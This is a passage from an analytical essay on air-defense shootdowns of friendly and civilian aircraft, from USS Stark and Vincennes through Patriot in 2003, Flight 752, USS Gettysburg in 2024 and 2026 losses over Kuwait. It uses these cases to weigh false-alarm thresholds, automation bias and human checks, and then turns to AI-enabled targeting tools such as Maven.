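The crew knew the aircraft was an Iraqi fighter but did not expect it to attack. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. The United States was protecting countries that supported Iraq in its war, so shooting down an Iraqi pilot by mistake would have seriously embarrassed it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, controllers on American radar planes labeled these flights "strike support general" rather than "hostile". A year later, an order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy biased crews toward treating aircraft as hostile.

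The operator of the ship's system for detecting radar signals had also switched off the sound of its missile alarm. He later explained that it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. If an alarm's threshold is too low, people may learn to ignore it or turn it off, and then miss a real attack. In this case the sound might not have helped, because the operator saw no warning on his screen.

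*Stark*'s crew could have prepared to defend the ship without firing at a pilot who might be innocent. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. When it came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. On *Stark*, nobody was at the weapons control position when the attack began, and the automatic gun that might have shot down the missiles remained on standby.

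### How the attack changed the rules

Soon after the attack, President Reagan described the order of battle for American ships as "defend yourselves", according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. In the same report, the American admiral in the Gulf said that the rules of engagement had not changed and that his ships were not there "to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately".

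The rules of engagement in force when *Stark* was attacked already permitted the ship to fire first. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and the Navy's investigators considered them sufficient for the ship to defend itself. In his review of the *Vincennes* case for the U.S. Department of Defense, Admiral Crowe wrote that the revision after *Stark* clarified commanders' authority to act against hostile intent and emphasized their "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews.

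In September 1987, the United States reissued a notice warning aircraft in the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves. Under the notice, a pilot who did not answer, or who flew in a threatening manner, might be at risk from American defenses. This increased the danger to an airliner that failed to answer, even though its silence was no better evidence of an attack than before.

The Navy also reprimanded *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer, who had held fire, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The U.S. Naval Institute's article on *Stark* ended by warning against sending "mentally disarmed men into harm's way." It was published in May 1988, the month *Vincennes* joined the force in the Gulf.

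The rules had widened again in April 1988, when Reagan, according to Cox, allowed American ships to fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. Until then, American ships could maneuver aggressively to deter such attacks but could fire only in self-defense. The change did not concern aircraft, but it gave American captains more reasons to fight Iranian boats. *Vincennes* was fighting boats when Flight 655 took off.

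The attack on *Stark* clearly influenced the rules that governed *Vincennes*, since Crowe says so himself. Captain Rogers might still have fired under the earlier rules, which also allowed a captain to act against an imminent threat. The main effect of the revision and the reprimands was probably to show captains which error their superiors feared more.

Better use of the available information might have prevented both disasters. The Mirage's radar locked on to *Stark* twice, while Flight 655 emitted no fighter radar. A captain who gave radar emissions more weight than course, speed or radio silence would have been more suspicious of the Mirage and less suspicious of the airliner. Commander Carlson on *Sides* judged Flight 655 harmless partly because he saw no radar emissions from it. An attacker may keep its radar off until the last moment, but radar emissions distinguished these two aircraft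 better than the evidence the ships' crews relied on.

### A worked example

Suppose an air defense force observes 10,000 friendly tracks and 10 enemy missiles during a war. It engages 0.02 percent of the friendly tracks, or two, and 90 percent of the missiles, or nine. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, are against friends. The inputs are invented, but they produce the same proportion as Patriot's record in 2003.

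The computer in this example is very accurate. A missile has a 90 percent chance of receiving the label "missile" and a friendly track has a 0.02 percent chance, so the label is 4,500 times as likely for a missile. But friends outnumber missiles by 1,000 to one. Combining the two gives the odds that a labeled track really is a missile:

4,500 × 1/1,000 = 4.5 to 1

The ratio of friends to missiles comes from the base rate, the share of each kind of object in the sky before anyone looks at the evidence. Philip Coyle said in *Patriot Plane Postmortem* (2003) that almost any aircraft in Iraq was "either ours or British."

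Now suppose commanders tighten the threshold, so that the force engages only 0.005 percent of friendly tracks but also only 70 percent of missiles. The table compares this case with one in which the force has better information, such as more reliable IFF, and one in which it faces a much heavier missile attack. An average of 0.5 friends engaged means about one such error for every two such wars.

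| Situation | Friends engaged | Missiles engaged | Missiles missed | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, original threshold | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 missiles, tighter threshold | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 7% |
| 10 missiles, better information | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 missiles, original threshold | 2 | 90 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 missiles, tighter threshold | 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 0.7% |

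With 10 missiles, tightening the threshold saves 1.5 friendly aircraft on average and lets two more missiles through. Tightening is worthwhile if losing a friendly aircraft is more than about 1.3 times as bad as letting one missile through (2 ÷ 1.5). With 100 missiles and the same error rates, it saves the same 1.5 aircraft but lets 20 more missiles through, so losing an aircraft would have to be more than about 13 times as bad. The right threshold therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft and missiles are in the sky and on how much damage each kind of error does.

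The damage from a missile that gets through is hard to predict. Most missiles with ordinary warheads would hit empty ground or a few vehicles, but one with a chemical warhead might kill many people in a crowded camp. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition in 2003 feared chemical warheads enough to want to destroy missiles at high altitude. That fear made a loose threshold for ballistic missiles easier to justify.

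The same argument doesn't justify the criteria that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado. Those criteria were for anti-radiation missiles, which normally come from aircraft, and Iraq flew no aircraft during the war. Tightening the criteria would not have changed Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles. The Army could therefore have reduced the risk of that false alarm while missing almost no additional attackers, though it could not have been sure beforehand that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground.

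### Whether control adds to military capability

The worked example treats friendly losses as the price of a stronger defense. A rival view is that a weapon its crew can control is also a more useful weapon. The argument has three steps:

1. Friendly aircraft and crews are part of the force, so shooting them down weakens it.
2. Commanders restrict weapons that they do not trust.
3. A weapon that people can predict and stop will face fewer restrictions, so the force will be able to use it more.

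The first step is clearly true, and in 2003 the harm went beyond the aircraft that Patriot shot down. "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," an F-16 pilot said in a history of the air campaign quoted by Trench Art. According to the same history, crews became noticeably more stressed whenever they flew within a Patriot's range. Pilots have less attention for the mission when they are also trying to avoid an ally's radar.

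There is also good evidence for the second step, since the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. The restriction therefore did the coalition no measurable harm, but it might have been disastrous if Iraq had fired another 10 missiles at crowded bases.

The evidence for the third step is weaker. The restriction outlasted the Army's improvements to training and oversight, but Hawley thought these improvements were incomplete, so commanders may have had good reason to keep it. Even so, the case suggests that trust returns slowly after an accident. It therefore supports building control into a weapon early more than it supports expecting quick benefits from later repairs.

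The economics paper *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their resources between safety and performance. In the model, higher performance can increase the resources needed for a given level of safety. The parameter θ measures this "safety tax." If θ is 0.5, a developer who raises performance by 10 percent and devotes the same resources to safety gets about 5 percent less of it.

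The paper also says that people are unlikely to buy products such as self-driving cars unless they are both safe and capable. Commanders in 2003 applied a similar standard, but only after the accidents.

### The objection from mass missile attack

The most serious objection to human checks is that crews run out of time when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to engage 20 missiles and needs 10 seconds to check each track. In semi-automatic mode, where a human must approve each shot, the crew can check only six and the other 14 get through. In automatic mode, the system can engage all 20 if it has enough interceptors.

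Hawley accepts that some situations clearly require highly automated air defense, above all a "saturation attack" by large numbers of ballistic missiles.

Human checks are also less valuable in such an attack because the base rate of missiles is higher. With 100 missiles among the 10,000 friendly tracks, the odds that a labeled track is a missile rise from 4.5:1 to 45:1. A person who overrules the computer is therefore much more likely to be wrong, even though the computer is no more accurate.

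This is an argument for using automatic mode in some conditions, not for leaving it on permanently. A crew that deliberately switches to automatic mode during a mass attack, and knows how to switch back, has more control than one that doesn't realize the system is in that mode.

The hardest case is a mass attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected that in future wars, unlike in Iraq, Patriot would have to defend against missiles and aircraft simultaneously. It recommended, among other things, creating safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Corridors help because the crew has the information before the attack starts and doesn't have to spend time getting it during the attack. But an enemy who discovers the route could use it too.

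### Who bears the cost

The argument that control adds to capability is strongest when the victims belong to the force that fired. The coalition lost three airmen and their aircraft to its own Patriot missiles. But the US Navy lost no one when *Vincennes* killed 290 people on an airliner, so those deaths did not directly weaken its forces.

| | *Stark*, 1987 | Flight 655, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
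| Error | Miss | False alarm | False alarms |
| Deaths | 37 American sailors | 290 people on an airliner | Three allied airmen |
| Penalties | Two officers reprimanded | None | None announced; an Army board recommended one reprimand |
| Immediate effect on the use of weapons | Rules encouraged captains to fire sooner | No similar restriction reported | Crews lost the authority to fire on their own |

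The officers of *Stark* lost their careers over their error, but the officers of *Vincennes* did not. The victims' nationality alone doesn't explain leniency toward those who fire at the wrong target, because US Central Command also declined to punish the Patriot crews. The clearer difference between 1988 and 2003 is how quickly commanders restricted the weapon. In 2003 they restricted Patriot twice within about two weeks, whereas the reviews of the 1988 shootdown led mainly to studies, training and proposals for better displays.

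The Patriot errors in 2003 may have drawn a stronger response than the *Vincennes* error partly because the people at risk had power over the weapon. Air Force pilots flew through the areas that Patriot units defended, and the Air Force had operational control of those units. Iranian passengers had no comparable influence over the US Navy. But Patriot also made two fatal errors in 11 days, which suggested a continuing fault, whereas *Vincennes* made one error during a gun battle that Crowe blamed on Iran. A single loss in 2003 might have produced a milder response.

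The United States took a long time to pay for the deaths in 1988, although the President offered the victims' families *ex gratia* payments, which are made without admitting a legal duty, soon after the shootdown. *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a US government legal opinion, says he made the offer for humanitarian reasons. Iran wanted a condemnation as well as money. It first went to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and was unhappy with the response, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. It then sued at the International Court of Justice.

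In August 1994, the two governments told the court that they were negotiating, and they signed a settlement on 9 February 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recognized the shootdown as a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret" for the deaths. The agreement contains no admission of fault and states that it sets no legal precedent. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* records that the case ended on 22 February, more than seven and a half years after the shootdown.

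Newspapers reported the value of the settlement as $131.8 million, but only $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 for each person killed. The agreement also settled unrelated claims. An award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) shows that the total included the balance of an account connected with those claims and money formerly held at a Philadelphia bank. According to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, the State Department said no American money would go to Iran's government.

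The settlement therefore cost the government money, but the sum was small by military standards and came late. The Navy's initial estimate for repairing and re-equipping *Stark* was $142 million, more than twice the amount for the Iranian families. A payment that the government might make eight years later was unlikely to influence the officials who decided how to train the *Vincennes* crew or design the ship's displays. The shootdown also damaged the Navy's reputation and relations with Iran, and this harm is harder to measure and might have mattered more.

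### Competition between states

A state that competes with others in military technology benefits from preventing fratricide, even without a treaty or any effort by its rivals. It keeps the aircraft and crews it would otherwise have shot down, and its commanders can use their weapons more freely. But its leaders have to recognize the risk before the losses occur. The US Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode despite test results and warnings about the system.

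Competition can make leaders less willing to heed such warnings. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people use the supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning established safety engineering methods, which makes military systems less safe and less secure. If so, governments may give up control for speed even when keeping control would make them stronger.

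*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Governments have more advisers and more to lose than players in a game, so the result is only suggestive. But a state that believes it is losing a race may well accept a looser threshold or less testing.

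*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps clarify why it matters who bears the risk. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a common disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but when it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would gain by abandoning it alone. Slowing down is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress from each other.

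The disaster in this model harms the competitors themselves, so it resembles fratricide more than the death of foreign civilians. If it harmed only outsiders whom neither competitor cared about, both would have reason to act as though the risk were low. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the hazard that each competitor imposes on others, an externality, as one of three separate motives for racing. Applied to air defense, this reasoning suggests that self-interest will do more to protect allied pilots than foreign passengers, unless courts, allies or the public impose penalties for civilian deaths.

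Military self-interest can also favor remedies that protect friendly military aircraft but not airliners. Mode 5 IFF and safe return corridors, for example, help a crew recognize its own side's aircraft. Tighter criteria for identifying a missile, or a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing, would protect airliners as well.

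## Whether the errors recurred in shootdowns from 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, air defenses have destroyed an airliner near Tehran, a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and, according to US Central Command, three US Air Force fighters over Kuwait. The Red Sea case is the best test of the earlier reforms, because the same navy fired from the same class of ship as in 1988, with newer IFF and data links. Iran took no part in the American reforms, so the Tehran case shows only whether similar errors happen elsewhere. The Kuwait case would test the changes to Patriot if a Patriot fired, but officials have not identified the weapon. All the American aircrews survived, so those losses were friendly fire but not fratricide in the strict sense.

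### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for a counterattack. A few hours later, an air defense unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Flight 752 within minutes of its takeoff from Tehran's international airport, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit used a Tor-M1, a Russian-made system that carries its radar, missiles and crew on one vehicle. A Tor can detect and rank targets automatically, but according to Iran's account, an operator judged the aircraft hostile and launched two missiles about 30 seconds apart.

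Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, in its final report of March 2021, traced the misidentification to the crew's failure to realign the launcher with north after moving it. As a result, every bearing it displayed was wrong by 107 degrees. An aircraft southeast of the launcher, flying northwest on a course of about 305 degrees, would have appeared to be west-southwest of it, flying northeast on a course of about 52 degrees (305 + 107 − 360). The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

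The heading error only partly explains the misidentification, because it rotated the picture around the launcher, which changed bearings and courses but not range, speed or height. The operator could still have seen that the aircraft was climbing, and it had reached nearly 8,000 feet by the time the first missile exploded. The head of the Guards' aerospace force said the operator took it for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide. Cruise missiles normally fly low, so the climb was evidence against that identification.

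The operator tried to report the target to a command center, but the message did not get through. Iranian procedures did not allow him to fire without an order if he couldn't reach the center. These rules were stricter than the 2003 rules of engagement, which had permitted the Patriot crew to shoot at the Tornado in self-defense, but they depended on a frightened operator obeying them.

A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. It concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for making the mistake possible by leaving the airspace open to airliners while their air defenses were on high alert. The team also thought the Iranian report failed to explain why so many things had gone wrong in one unit. The team had no access to the launcher or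 its crew, so the account of the heading error still rests on evidence that Iran controlled.

The Tor crew's setup mistake made the data themselves wrong, which was not quite the fault in any of the earlier cases. The *Vincennes* crew misreported accurate data, and Patriot's computer applied criteria that were too broad. The closest parallel is the Patriot battery that had not loaded its Mode 1 codes and was also poorly connected to its headquarters.

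### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that had been attacking ships from Yemen. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missile passed close behind the other jet. *Gettysburg* has a later version of the Aegis system that *Vincennes* carried.

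The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The table follows the chronology that Shukla drew from it in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, with additions from Air Force Times. The date was still 21 December in Greenwich time, which was three hours behind local time.

| Time (Z) | Events |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | *Gettysburg* loses its Link 16 data link for almost three hours |
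| 18:21 | An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | American aircraft finish bombing Houthi targets; the Hawkeye tracks eight more threats, and some of the returning jets receive orders to help defend the ships |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last of the strike aircraft lands; a few fighters, tankers and the Hawkeye stay up |
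| 23:23 | *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announces that it is engaging the first |
| 23:25 | A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |

People made the decision to fire. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, writes that the ship's air defense officer, tactical action officer and captain took part, and that the captain fired in self-defense. The published accounts do not suggest that Aegis was in an automatic mode. Automation mattered earlier, when the crew relied on it to show which aircraft were friendly.

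The sailors on *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labeled the two jets "unknown". They were wrong, but their belief had some basis, because the last strike aircraft had landed more than 90 minutes earlier. The first jet had been serving as a tanker and had just refueled the second. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers shortly before *Gettysburg*, the carrier's escort, shot it down.

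A pilot landing on a carrier has to descend toward it, roughly as a missile attacking the carrier might. The Tornado had similarly met Patriot's criteria for a missile while descending toward its base in Kuwait. Returning friendly aircraft are therefore among the hardest to identify for an air defense crew that judges tracks mainly by their motion.

### The second and third aircraft

The crew of the second jet saw the first one explode and another missile then turn toward them. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners and asked the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, shaking the aircraft, and exploded in the water.

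Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* instead credits the ship with stopping this missile, and The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile deactivated before impact. The aircrew testified in the investigation that the missile chased them until it ran out of thrust, and their testimony is better evidence of how close it came.

The interval between the two shots is also uncertain. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) puts it at 92 seconds, while Shukla writes that a similar cycle followed in another 40 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events. The ship was about to fire on a third fighter when someone aboard shouted "abort", and the crew stopped.

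The investigators criticized the carrier's battle watch captain for giving no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. They also thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Subordinate commanders in the group could act without asking unless a superior overruled them, a system called command by negation. It allows fast reactions, but the superior has to notice a mistake and object before the missile leaves the ship. The admiral had at most 92 seconds to do both before the ship fired at the second crew.

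The firing also endangered a helicopter whose pilot was approaching *Gettysburg*'s deck with night-vision goggles. Nobody had warned the helicopter crew about the launch. The flash washed out the goggles, and the ship fired again while the helicopter was still close by.

### IFF and data-link faults

*Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing for weeks. Citing the watch officer's log, Shukla reports an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the final week. There were five in the five hours before the shootdown, roughly double that rate. The crew reset the equipment but did not tell the strike group, although its standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. Some of the failures left old replies on the screen, and others kept Mode 5 replies from appearing.

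The ship had other ways to recognize a friend, and most of them were also in trouble:

- Link 16, the radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, had been dropping out for days.
- The Cooperative Engagement Capability, which merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks, had known faults.
- The Hawkeye overhead had a problem with its radar.
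- *Gettysburg* had reduced the coverage of its own radar so that the helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, argued in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that several of these failures came from the ship's command and decision software. Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of an aircraft's radar emissions all pass through that software. Eyer alleged that all three got stuck there, and that the Navy had delivered the software with serious faults it did not disclose to the ship.

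The allegation matters because backup systems protect a crew only if they fail independently. Suppose three sources of identification each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 1,000 times. If one faulty program handles all three, they can fail together every time the program does. A shared error can also make false reports agree, as may have happened when several Patriot batteries gave matching reports before the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18.

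Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote in February 2025, months before the Navy released its findings. Navy officials later supported part of the account. One told TWZ that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it across the fleet and worked to correct the software. The official's statement confirms a software fault, but not that anyone knew about it beforehand and kept it from the crew.

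In Eyer's version, one operator on *Gettysburg* received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, an operator labeled it a "Vampire", meaning an incoming missile. If that is right, the crew lost the identification along with the old track. On *Vincennes*, the reuse of track number 4474 may have caused similar confusion. In both cases the information was attached to a track, and people needed to know that the track had changed.

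Eyer also describes a safeguard that should have prevented the shot. Before launching a missile, the ship automatically challenges the target and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This check works only if the reply reaches the weapon system, so a fault in handling replies would have removed both the crew's best evidence and the last automatic check.

After 2003, the Defense Science Board asked for better IFF and a shared air picture. *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets had Mode 5 and Link 16, which were meant to provide both. But when this newer equipment stops working, a friendly aircraft still appears as unknown, and a crew under attack may treat it as an enemy.

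### Training and the failure to speak up

The Washington Times reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some people on the ship had been on watch for more than nine hours, according to WHRO.

*Gettysburg* had also spent little time with the carrier it was protecting. The two ships had operated together on seven of the previous 45 days, and on 23 percent of the days with flying in the first three months of the deployment. Air Force Times reports that they were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea. The cruiser had rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown.

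The planning for that night made this worse. *Gettysburg* was in charge of the strike group's air and missile defense, while officers on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. Air wing staff could not remember anyone from the cruiser's air defense command attending the strike rehearsal. The crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which controllers would hand aircraft over. The captain told investigators he was surprised when the carrier reassigned strike jets to defense, and he had called his superiors to say so.

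U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up about a possible mistake and persisting until someone responds. The investigators wrote that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

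The crew fired about a minute after detecting the tracks, but most of the useful time came earlier. The crew could have reported the IFF failures that evening, warned the next watch, or asked the carrier which aircraft were still flying. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. Similarly, no one acted when an officer on *Vincennes* called "possible COMAIR".

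### Which earlier errors Gettysburg repeated

American Homefront Project (2025) quoted an analyst who, soon after the shootdown, compared it with *Vincennes* because that crew also believed it was under attack. The comparison fits the crews better than the equipment. Officers on both ships decided to fire during a real fight, had little time, and missed or ignored correct information. But the *Vincennes* computer had tracked the airliner accurately and recorded its civilian code, while *Gettysburg*'s systems failed to show the crew that the jets were friendly.

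The equipment failure is closer to the Tornado case, in which the firing crew also got no usable IFF reply, mistook a returning friendly aircraft for a missile and fired in self-defense. However, the Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators found faults on the ship that fired.

Automation bias explains more here than it did in 1988. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on "expectation and false belief" about whether Link 16 and IFF were working. This is the omission form of the bias, since better evidence existed that the investigators thought would have changed the decision.

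Whether the crew trusted the system more than they had reason to depends on whether they are judged by what their organization knew or by what the operator knew. Eleven logged IFF failures a day on a ship are good reason to distrust a missing reply, but an operator who has just come on watch and heard nothing about the failures lacks that reason. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, because the Army had not told them about the misclassifications it had found in tests.

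The case also bears on Jeffrey Ding's argument that decisions made during software development cause military accidents. Ding published it in November 2024, the month before the shootdown, so he could not have fitted the theory to this case. The theory would predict a fleetwide software fault in IFF, but the Navy's summary of contributing causes is about training, cohesion and backup. The software fault helps explain why the jets appeared as unknowns, and high reliability theory better explains why nobody identified them.

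The investigators judged the captain, Justin Hodges, more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but acknowledged that it was constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control. Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown. Air Force Times and TWZ write that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times adds that he had served a standard two-year tour, and Eyer writes that the Navy did not dismiss him. The Navy has refused to say whom it punished.

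### What the Navy changed

The Navy redacted many of the investigators' conclusions, so outsiders cannot check its later actions against a full list of recommendations. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. The investigating admiral wanted the report sent to dozens of commands so they could use it to revise their policies. Breaking Defense also mentions a new Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose job is to incorporate lessons from mishaps into training.

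The software repairs address the most specific fault, and they are worthwhile because of the number of ships affected, whatever role the fault played that night. The training initiatives are harder to assess because the public accounts don't describe them. Neither measure would necessarily stop a carrier group from sailing with a cruiser it has hardly worked with. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander above the strike group at the time, accepted some blame for this when he endorsed the report, writing that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

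Commanders also restricted operations, as they had restricted Patriot in 2003. Shukla writes that after the shootdown, the strike group flew much less and tightened its air defense procedures. This is further evidence that commanders limit weapons they have stopped trusting.

### The American fighters lost in 2026

On 2 March 2026, a few days into the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command described the losses as an apparent case of friendly fire involving Kuwaiti air defenses, according to *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026).

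That description doesn't identify the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but were withholding details until they investigated. It cited a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but wrote that most people suspected a Patriot, though it named no official who had said so. Abraham's December 2026 article gives no later finding.

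It is therefore still unknown whether automation played any part. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the case has little to do with surface air defenses. If a Patriot battery fired, investigators would need to establish its operating mode, how its computer had labeled the F-15Es, and whether the crew had approved each shot. Patriot mistook fighters for ballistic missiles in 2003, though New Lines Magazine doubted that a system watching for such missiles would confuse the two. No official finding supports the suggestion that AI was responsible.

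A shared cause is much more likely than three separate transponder failures. If each F-15E had a 1 in 50 chance of a transponder failure, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 125,000 flights. The shared cause could be wrong codes, a fault in the equipment that interrogated the transponders, or a crew that applied one hostile label to the whole formation. This reasoning applies whether a fighter or a Patriot fired, so it can't show which one did.

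On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile launches in the area (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The F-16 was evidently misidentified, but not by a surface air defense system. The full investigation continues. The Pentagon has since said it will use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

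### Causes compared across the cases

The table leaves out the F-16, because another aircraft fired on it.

| Case | Machine data or label wrong or missing | IFF reply missing or misread | Poor contact with other units | Useful evidence not used | System fired without a human decision to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
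| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Unknown | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Four of these crews misidentified an aircraft and then chose to fire, so requiring a person to approve each shot does not by itself prevent such errors. IFF problems also contributed to a shootdown before the switch to Mode 5 and another after it.

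The table contains only accidents, so it can't show how dangerous any of these causes is. At 11 failures a day, *Gettysburg*'s IFF failed about 77 times in the week before the shootdown, and the ship fired on friendly aircraft on one night. IFF failures may be present in most accidents and still rarely lead to one. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need to know how often crews facing the same faults identified aircraft correctly and how often they almost fired.

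Nobody has published those figures. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting against the Houthis, who had tried to attack the Navy over 200 times, but there is no public count of the friendly aircraft those ships tracked. The public learns about near misses haphazardly. Central Command's first statement about *Gettysburg* mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down, and official word of the other two came almost a year later. Business Insider reported that a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

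## What the cases imply for AI-enabled targeting

The computers in Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written. AI-enabled targeting relies on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to detect, classify, rank or recommend targets. The United States used it on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. How much we can learn about AI-enabled targeting from the older accidents depends on which of these tasks the software does and how long people have to check the result.

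### Three uses of AI in targeting

| Use | The machine's output | What people still decide | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor data | A label on an object, such as "truck" or "missile" | Whether the label is right and whether to strike | A friendly aircraft labeled as a missile |
| Nominating or ranking targets | A list of things to strike, sometimes with suggested weapons | Whether to approve each one | A former military building that is now a school |
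| Selecting and engaging targets | An attack | When to switch the weapon on and whether to stop it | A launch at a false track |

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, does the first two jobs. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select an object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program. Large language models help users ask questions about documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections.

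Every US combatant command uses Maven to analyze intelligence and operations, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS.

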